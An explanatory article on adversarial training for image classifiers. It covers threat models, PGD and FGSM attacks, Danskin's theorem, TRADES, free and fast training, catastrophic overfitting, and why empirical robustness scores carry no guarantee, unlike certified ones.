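# Adversarial training as an empirical defence: what it costs, how its robustness is measured, and why it carries no guarantee

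## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of defence

Adversarial training teaches a machine learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make it fail. Developers attack the model during training and train it to answer the altered inputs correctly. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most successful empirical defence, and few researchers would disagree. But it provides no proof of robustness, so a model that survives every attack its developers have tried may still fail against one that nobody has tried. Certified defences, the other kind, do provide proofs, though usually for models that make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

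Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the basic ideas are easiest to explain there.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, in effect a long list of pixel values, and returns one of k labels. Inside, a neural network computes a score for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss L, a number that is small when the correct label y scores well above the rest. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

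L = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)),

where z_y is the score of the correct label and the sum runs over the wrong labels i. If any wrong label scores as high as the right one, the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. So a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) built such inputs by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. One target was software that detects malicious PDFs by counting keywords. A simple linear detector almost always let a malicious file through once the attack had added five to ten keywords.

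Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network return a label they chose. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one figure, a network labels every altered photograph in a column "ostrich", although the average change was less than two of the 255 brightness steps a pixel can take.

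Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still got about half right. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although their changes were about sixteen times smaller. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Shifting each value by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the score by about 92. Shifting each by 0.03 in a random direction moves it by only around 2, because the shifts mostly cancel.

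### What the attacker may do

No classifier can resist an attacker who may replace the whole image, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

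Researchers usually express an attacker's capability as a limit on the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original image x. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the Euclidean length of δ). The perturbation radius ε is the largest size allowed. The inputs within that distance of x form a ball around it, which is box-shaped for the ℓ∞ norm.

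Computers store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value at once by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes across all these values. With a radius of 36/255, the attacker can move one value by 36 steps or spread the change evenly, moving each value by about two thirds of a step.

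The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, which means knowing the network's architecture, its weights and how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Secrecy can also add little protection. When Biggio and colleagues hid the PDF detector from the attacker, who had to train a substitute on 100 samples, the attack succeeded only slightly less often.

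These threat models are narrow. Real attackers need not keep their changes within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball, and Carlini and colleagues concede that resistance within one does not imply resistance to realistic attacks. They argue that it is still worth studying because a model that fails this easy, well-defined test will almost certainly fail harder ones.

Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Its customary ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, though many papers on certified methods also report results at 2/255. ImageNet has more than a million full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Image size matters a good deal, and De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues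 (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, left ImageNet out of their comparison because the certified methods they studied did not scale to it.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move first. Their robust training problem is:

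minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of L*(x, y), where L*(x, y) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The inner maximum L* is the worst-case loss, the highest loss an attacker can cause by moving x within the ball. Finding it means finding the strongest possible attack on the network. The outer minimisation then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If L* at some image is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation of that image produces a wrong answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

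Nobody knows how to compute L* fast enough. Trying every altered image is infeasible because at radius 8/255 each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Another approach uses the network's structure. Most image classifiers consist of ReLUs, units that output max(0, t) for an input t. Each ReLU is either on (it passes t along) or off (it outputs zero). If we fix which units are on, the whole network becomes linear, and computers can quickly optimise a linear function over a box. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is too many to check one by one in a large network.

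Could some method avoid going through the patterns? Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that none can do so efficiently in every case, because the verification problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements q₁, q₂, q₃ be true. For each clause a ReLU helps to compute

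1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the statements is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. Its output can reach the number of clauses only if some input satisfies them all, so a fast way to find out how high the output can go would also solve 3-SAT fast.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a gap. Inputs to a network can take any value between 0 and 1, and the unit they added to restrict inputs to 0 or 1 did not exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, replaced that unit with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states the result for the case relevant here,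 maximizing the loss over a box of perturbations.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives a similar result for approximating the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network, measured by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

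These theorems concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, even though a naive count gives 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns for each network. Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that a little random noise in the weights does not remove the hard cases, but noted that this does not mean typical trained networks are hard to verify.

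The more immediate obstacle is that training requires finding the inner maximum again for every image on every pass through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a hundred passes would need five million exact solutions, on networks much larger than those Katz and colleagues verified.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

Both kinds of defence replace L* with something cheaper. An attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps, returns one altered image inside the ball. The loss there, L_adv, cannot exceed the maximum over the whole ball. A relaxation works from the other side. It replaces the set of outputs that the network can really produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it, for instance by tracking a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. The worst loss over the larger set, L_ver, cannot be less than the worst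 loss over the real one. Hence

L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_ver.

Empirical defences, of which adversarial training is the chief example, lower L_adv. Certified defences in their original form lower L_ver. (Randomized smoothing, a certified defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, reaches its guarantee by another route.)

A toy network shows how each bound can mislead. Its input is a single number x, which starts at 0 and can be changed to any value from −1 to 1. Two ReLUs compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The correct label beats the only wrong label by a margin of c − a − b = c − |x|, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

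Suppose c is 0.8. At x = 1 the margin is −0.2, so the classifier is wrong there, and the true worst-case loss is 0.80. But standard software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, so a gradient attack that starts at x = 0 stays there and returns a loss of 0.37. A developer who trusted that figure would conclude that there was nothing to fix. Starting the attack from a random point would prevent this particular failure, but in a real network nobody can list all the places where an attack may get stuck.

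Now suppose c is 1.5. The margin never drops below 0.5, so no allowed input fools the classifier, and the worst-case loss is 0.47. A relaxation that bounds a and b separately gives each a maximum of 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and its upper bound on the loss is 0.97. The margin could reach −0.5 only if x equalled 1 and −1 at the same time, but training on L_ver would still change the weights to guard against that case.

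Both errors occur in practice. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first appeared, wrongly, to be much more robust than the other detectors. The networks' scores were nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the attack stopped after a few steps. It did far better once the researchers added a term that pulled the altered files towards harmless ones. De Bartolomeis and colleagues warn that even good modern attacks may substantially underestimate the true error.

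De Palma and colleagues report that training on loose bounds significantly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that this is why newer certified methods train on a blend of the two bounds. The blend is no longer a valid upper bound, so the proof has to come after training, from a separate program called a verifier, which tries to show for each image that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

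### Four kinds of accuracy

The same two-sided picture applies to the scores that researchers publish. Four of them need separate names:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly.
- True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, often AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.
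- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the model is correct under every allowed perturbation.

Take any one test image. If a sound verifier proves the model correct on the whole ball, then the model is correct on the whole ball. And if it is correct on the whole ball, it is correct at the one point the attack picked. Counting over all test images gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

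Suppose an attack leaves 50 of 100 images correctly classified and a verifier proves 30 of them safe. True robust accuracy then lies somewhere between 30% and 50%. The 20 images in between are ones that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to prove, and either tool may be the one at fault. (Papers that report robust error instead of accuracy turn the inequality around, so that attacks give the lower bound.)

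The ordering applies to a single model, threat model and set of test images. It does not determine how the certified accuracy of one network compares with the empirical accuracy of another, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between the two kinds of defence. For randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single adversarial example inside the certified radius proves a certificate false. A single example can't refute an empirical score, because a model with 50% robust accuracy has already failed on half the images. To refute the score, someone has to build a stronger attack and run the whole test again.

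## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is ordinary training with an attack added to every step. In ordinary training, the network sees the data in small random batches, perhaps 128 images at a time, and after each batch the training program moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In adversarial training, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
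2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image, looking for a perturbation within the radius ε that raises the loss.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.

Each perturbed image keeps its original label, so a perturbed image of a cat is still labelled as a cat. The attack always targets the network's current weights, because a network trained on adversarial examples made once, in advance, could learn those particular images and stay vulnerable to new ones.

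### The single-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack for step 2, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

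A classifier with only two inputs illustrates the formula. Its score is w·x with weights w = (2, −1), and the input x = (0.5, 0.2) has the correct label +1. The margin is 2(0.5) − 0.2 = 0.8, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.371. Lowering the first input or raising the second reduces the margin, so with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, FGSM moves x to (0.4, 0.3). The margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.474.

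For a linear classifier, no allowed perturbation does more damage than FGSM's, because each input contributes to the score separately and FGSM moves each one as far as allowed in the harmful direction. The worst-case margin is therefore the original margin minus ε‖w‖₁, where ε is the perturbation radius and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one can train directly on this formula without running the attack. In their test on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a radius of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

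In step 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked point is −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3). A step against this gradient with a step size of 1 (much larger than usual, to make the effect visible) changes w to (2.151, −0.887). The worst-case loss around the original input drops from 0.474 to 0.439.

In a deep network FGSM is no longer exact, because the gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. As the input moves, ReLUs switch on and off and the slope changes. Suppose a small network has the margin

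0.5 − x + 3 · max(0, x − 0.05),

and x starts at 0 with a radius of 0.1. The slope at 0 is −1, so FGSM moves x all the way to 0.1. But the margin there is 0.55, which is higher than before the attack. The lowest margin, 0.45, lies at x = 0.05, and the attack jumped straight over it.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, weighting clean and attacked images equally in the loss. On MNIST at radius 0.25, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error rate at 86% or more, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

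### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the slope after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel value to within the radius of its original value. For example, suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original image, the radius is 8 and the step size is 2. The attack starts from a random point in the ball, where this value might be 105. If raising it keeps increasing the loss, the first two steps take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108.

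Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven attack steps of size 2/255 at radius 8/255. The recipe has changed little since. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of the same size at the same radius. Ten such steps can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. They also make each training update take several times as much computation as an ordinary one.

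The random start helps the attack avoid getting stuck at the original image. As Mądry and colleagues point out, it also makes repeated attacks on the same batch unnecessary, because each image gets a new starting point on the next pass through the data.

PGD would find the low point in the last example. But it can fail when the loss has several peaks, because it climbs the one uphill from its starting point, and there may be a higher peak elsewhere in the ball.

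### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the perturbed images as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and would change when they do. It is not obvious why training can ignore this.

The usual answer is a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at weights θ and perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that g is differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

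∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

To compute the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights, it is enough to find the worst perturbation and differentiate the loss with that perturbation held constant. A tiny change in the weights may also change the worst perturbation, but the effect of this on the loss is too small to alter the gradient.

The linear example confirms this. Its worst-case loss has an explicit formula, log(1 + exp(0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|) − w·x)), which already accounts for the attacker's response. Differentiating it with respect to w gives −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3), the same gradient that step 3 used.

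Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. PGD finds a perturbation with high loss, but nobody can show that it has the highest loss in the ball. ReLUs also create kinks where the loss has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. For the first problem, they suggested applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the point PGD found does have the highest loss. The update then lowers the worst-case loss within that region, but the theorem does not cover the rest of the ball.

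*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that an attack that stops well short of the maximum can give a misleading direction for updating the weights, and that practitioners routinely stop early to save time. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

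Even at an exact maximiser, a step against the gradient may not lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the step can fail when several perturbations tie for worst, which disproves a corollary by Mądry and colleagues that it works at any exact maximiser. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, present the counterexample in a few lines. Let θ be a single number, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be θδ. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximiser. If δ = 1 is chosen, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the update lowers θ. But the worst-case loss is |θ|, which rises whichever way θ moves from 0.

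The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and mistakenly concludes that the loss must fall when they move the other way. A function with a kink can rise in both directions, as |θ| does from θ = 0.

In this example, θ = 0 is already the best possible value, so no update could have helped. But whenever two perturbations tie, a change of weights that lowers the loss at one may raise it at the other, even if better weights exist. Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but near-ties seem to be common. Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart, at similar losses.

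Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update and found that it improved robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, plain PGD training still did better, and they say current theory cannot explain why. So the case for the standard method rests much more on experiments than on Danskin's theorem.

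### High loss and wrong answers

Even if PGD always found the perturbation with the highest loss, it could still miss the wrong answers that the developer cares about. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the highest-loss perturbation can leave the model's answer correct even when another allowed perturbation would make it wrong.

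An attack that maximises the loss can miss an adversarial example. Suppose there are ten labels, and one perturbation leads the network to put a probability of 0.11 on the correct label, 0.09 on one wrong label and 0.10 on each of the other eight. The cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, is 2.21, but the answer is still right. Another perturbation leads it to put 0.49 on the correct label and 0.51 on a wrong one, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. The attack will choose the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

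Robey and colleagues conclude that training on perturbations that maximise the loss guarantees no improvement in robustness. This slightly overstates the problem, because a true worst-case loss below 0.69 still rules out adversarial examples. Their objection is stronger where the loss stays above that level, as it does for many CIFAR-10 images.

One proposed remedy gives the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label, the attack looks for the perturbation that raises that label's score furthest above the correct label's, then keeps the most successful one. Training still adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The method needs one attack for every wrong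 label, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

### The experiments that established the method

In 2017 few researchers expected anyone to solve the inner maximisation well enough for training. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD on the same images from many random starting points. In 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off at similar values. Even with up to 100,000 starts on a handful of images, no run ended at a loss far above the others. The perturbations, however, lay about as far apart as random points in the ball.

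Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The 100,000 starts are good evidence for this, because they would almost certainly have found a much higher peak if even one start in 10,000 led to one. But the test cannot rule out higher peaks that PGD hardly ever reaches, which Mądry and colleagues admitted might exist.

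They then trained each of two networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways. One network was ten times wider than the other. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly at radius 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
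| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, although an effective attack should lower accuracy, and PGD fooled them on every image. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them. At smaller radii, FGSM comes closer to PGD and is a more reasonable attack to train against.

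PGD training produced real resistance but lowered clean accuracy, by 13 points for the simple network and 8 for the wide one. Network size mattered even more on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the images, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

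The method worked best on the larger MNIST network. With ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack at radius 0.3. With PGD training, it classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 93.2% after a 40-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues found that the PGD-trained network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each acting as a threshold that removed faint grey values. This suits digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. But when the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

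All these scores depend on the strength of the attack. With 20 random starts of 100 steps each, accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.2% to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, the wide network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. These drops seem slightly at odds with the finding that all runs end at similar losses. The likely explanation is that many images lie close to the decision boundary, where a slightly higher loss is enough to change the prediction. Later tests with stronger attacks lowered the scores of such models further.

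The protection is also tied to the radius used in training. Against attacks a little larger than 0.3, accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply.

### TRADES

Standard adversarial training uses only adversarial images, and developers cannot choose how much accuracy on clean images to give up. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss that lets developers set this trade-off.

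Their starting point is that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the clean image wrong already, or it gets the clean image right but the image lies so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation carries it across. The share of images that fail under attack is the sum of the two. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

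Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the labels, and Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far a perturbation can move the prediction from its value on the clean image, and lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

The attack therefore looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The gradient is zero at the clean image, where the two predictions agree, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise before starting the attack. The second term does not use the correct label either, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

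The weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network with a range of weights and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5%. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Robustness therefore rose sharply for the first few points of clean accuracy lost, and much less for later ones. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed with β.

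Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input lies within ε of the next stripe, so an attacker can always change its answer. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. The example does not show whether the trade-off is also unavoidable for real images, such as photographs of cats and trucks.

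On a larger network, the model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy under the same 20-step attack. TRADES with β = 1 did slightly better on both, at 88.6% and 49.1%. With β = 6, its robust accuracy rose to 56.6%, but its clean accuracy fell to 84.9%. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, though adding steps to the same attack is a weaker test than using a different attack. TRADES is still used. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained their models with it, at β = 5, on large sets of synthetic images.

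### Why developers adopted it

De Palma and colleagues credit the success of adversarial training to its effectiveness and simplicity. The attack needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which training software can already compute. Developers can therefore keep their architecture and most of their training code, and add a loop that perturbs each batch.

Adversarial training does not slow down the finished model, because the attack runs only during training. The result is an ordinary network that classifies an image in a single pass, whereas randomized smoothing has to run the network many times for every image. Each prediction takes more computation only if the developer needs a wider network to withstand PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did.

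## The cost of training and the single-step shortcuts

Almost all the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack inside each training step. Researchers have therefore tried to train with an attack that needs much less computation, ideally a single FGSM step. In the most common tests, single-step training now works about as well as PGD training. But it can also fail abruptly, and testing the model with the attack used in training does not reveal the failure.

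### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass goes back through the layers to compute gradients. An ordinary training step needs one of each. A PGD attack with K steps adds K more pairs, so each adversarial training step needs K + 1. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this count in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. By this count, the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues takes 8 times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten-step training takes 11 times as much.

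Bartoldson and colleagues put their own ten-step training at only 9 times, because they count more finely. A full backward pass does two jobs at each layer: it computes the gradient for the layer's weights and the gradient for the layer's inputs. Each job takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step costs 3 forward passes in all. An attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so it can skip the first job, and each attack step costs 2. Their training step, which uses the TRADES loss, then adds up as follows:

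- ten attack steps: 20
- one pass over the clean images, which the attack needs for comparison: 1
- forward passes over the clean and the attacked images for the loss: 2
- a backward pass through both sets of images: 4

The total is 27, or 9 times the 3 for ordinary training. With the plain adversarial loss, the same count gives a ratio of (2K + 3)/3 for K attack steps, which is 7.7 for ten steps and 5.7 for seven. The simpler estimate of K + 1 is right for software that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them. Actual running times also depend on the hardware. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for seven-step training, a ratio of 6.9.

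Adversarial training on ImageNet required more computing power than most groups had. Shafahi and colleagues note that one earlier team used 128 GPUs to train against a 30-step attack.

### "Free" training

A full backward pass can compute gradients for both the image and the weights, but PGD training uses only one of the two at a time. Shafahi and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses both after each pass. It updates the weights to lower the loss and simultaneously moves the perturbation by a full step of ε to raise it.

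This gives each image only one attack step per update, which is too few. So the algorithm trains on the same batch m times in a row, and the perturbation builds up from one repeat to the next. To keep the total number of updates constant, it divides the number of passes through the data by m. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch.

With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network classified 86.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 46.8% after a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255. The seven-step model of Mądry and colleagues scored about one percentage point higher on clean images and one point lower under attack. Fewer repeats made the training attacks weaker, and with m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%, though clean accuracy rose to 91.5%.

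On ImageNet, free training reached 43% robust accuracy at radius 2/255 in about two days on four GPUs. At radius 4/255, its accuracy against a 100-step attack was 31.8%, while training with two PGD steps reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long.

### "Fast" training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (*Fast is better than free*, 2020) asked why free training worked when plain FGSM training did not, although both take full-sized steps. They guessed that free training's leftover perturbation helped simply because it was not zero. Their method starts from a random point in the ball, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to the ball and updates the weights. By the simple count, this takes twice as much computation as ordinary training.

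Several CIFAR-10 networks were trained at radius 8/255 and attacked with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. All the runs used half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule designed for speed.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
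| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

The paper's best-known result is a network that reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from changes to the training schedule and arithmetic and from a smaller network. With those same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so FGSM accounted for less than a threefold speedup. In the paper's own table, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust than the FGSM method. Wong and colleagues describe the two as equally effective, which holds only against the older published figures.

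Fast training did produce real robustness, however. On MNIST, an exact verifier run on small networks proved 96.8% of test digits safe at radius 0.1 after fast training and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet, fast training matched free training's 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours instead of 52.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. These networks become moderately robust, stay so for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then lose all their robustness.

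Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at radius 8/255. For about 22 epochs, FGSM perturbations were nearly as damaging as PGD perturbations, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

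Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting as it happened by saving the network every few dozen batches. First, the FGSM attack direction drifted away from the PGD direction over 200 to 300 batches, with the cosine between them falling from 0.79 to 0.32. Robust accuracy then dropped within about 75 batches, a fraction of an epoch. Images classified by the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same stretch, so a developer watching the clean and FGSM scores would have seen only improvement.

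The standard explanation is that the network stops being locally linear. Early in training, the loss is close to linear within each perturbation ball, so FGSM works nearly as well as it does on a linear classifier. But training can lower the loss at the FGSM point either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM picks a harmless perturbation.

Here is a one-input example of the second. Let the margin be

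0.5 − 12x + 30 · max(0, x − 0.05),

with x starting at 0 and a radius of 0.1. FGSM jumps over the low point and lands at x = 0.1, where the margin is 0.8, higher than the 0.5 at the clean input. But at x = 0.05 the margin is −0.1, and the answer is wrong. Training at x = 0.1 gives the network no reason to repair this.

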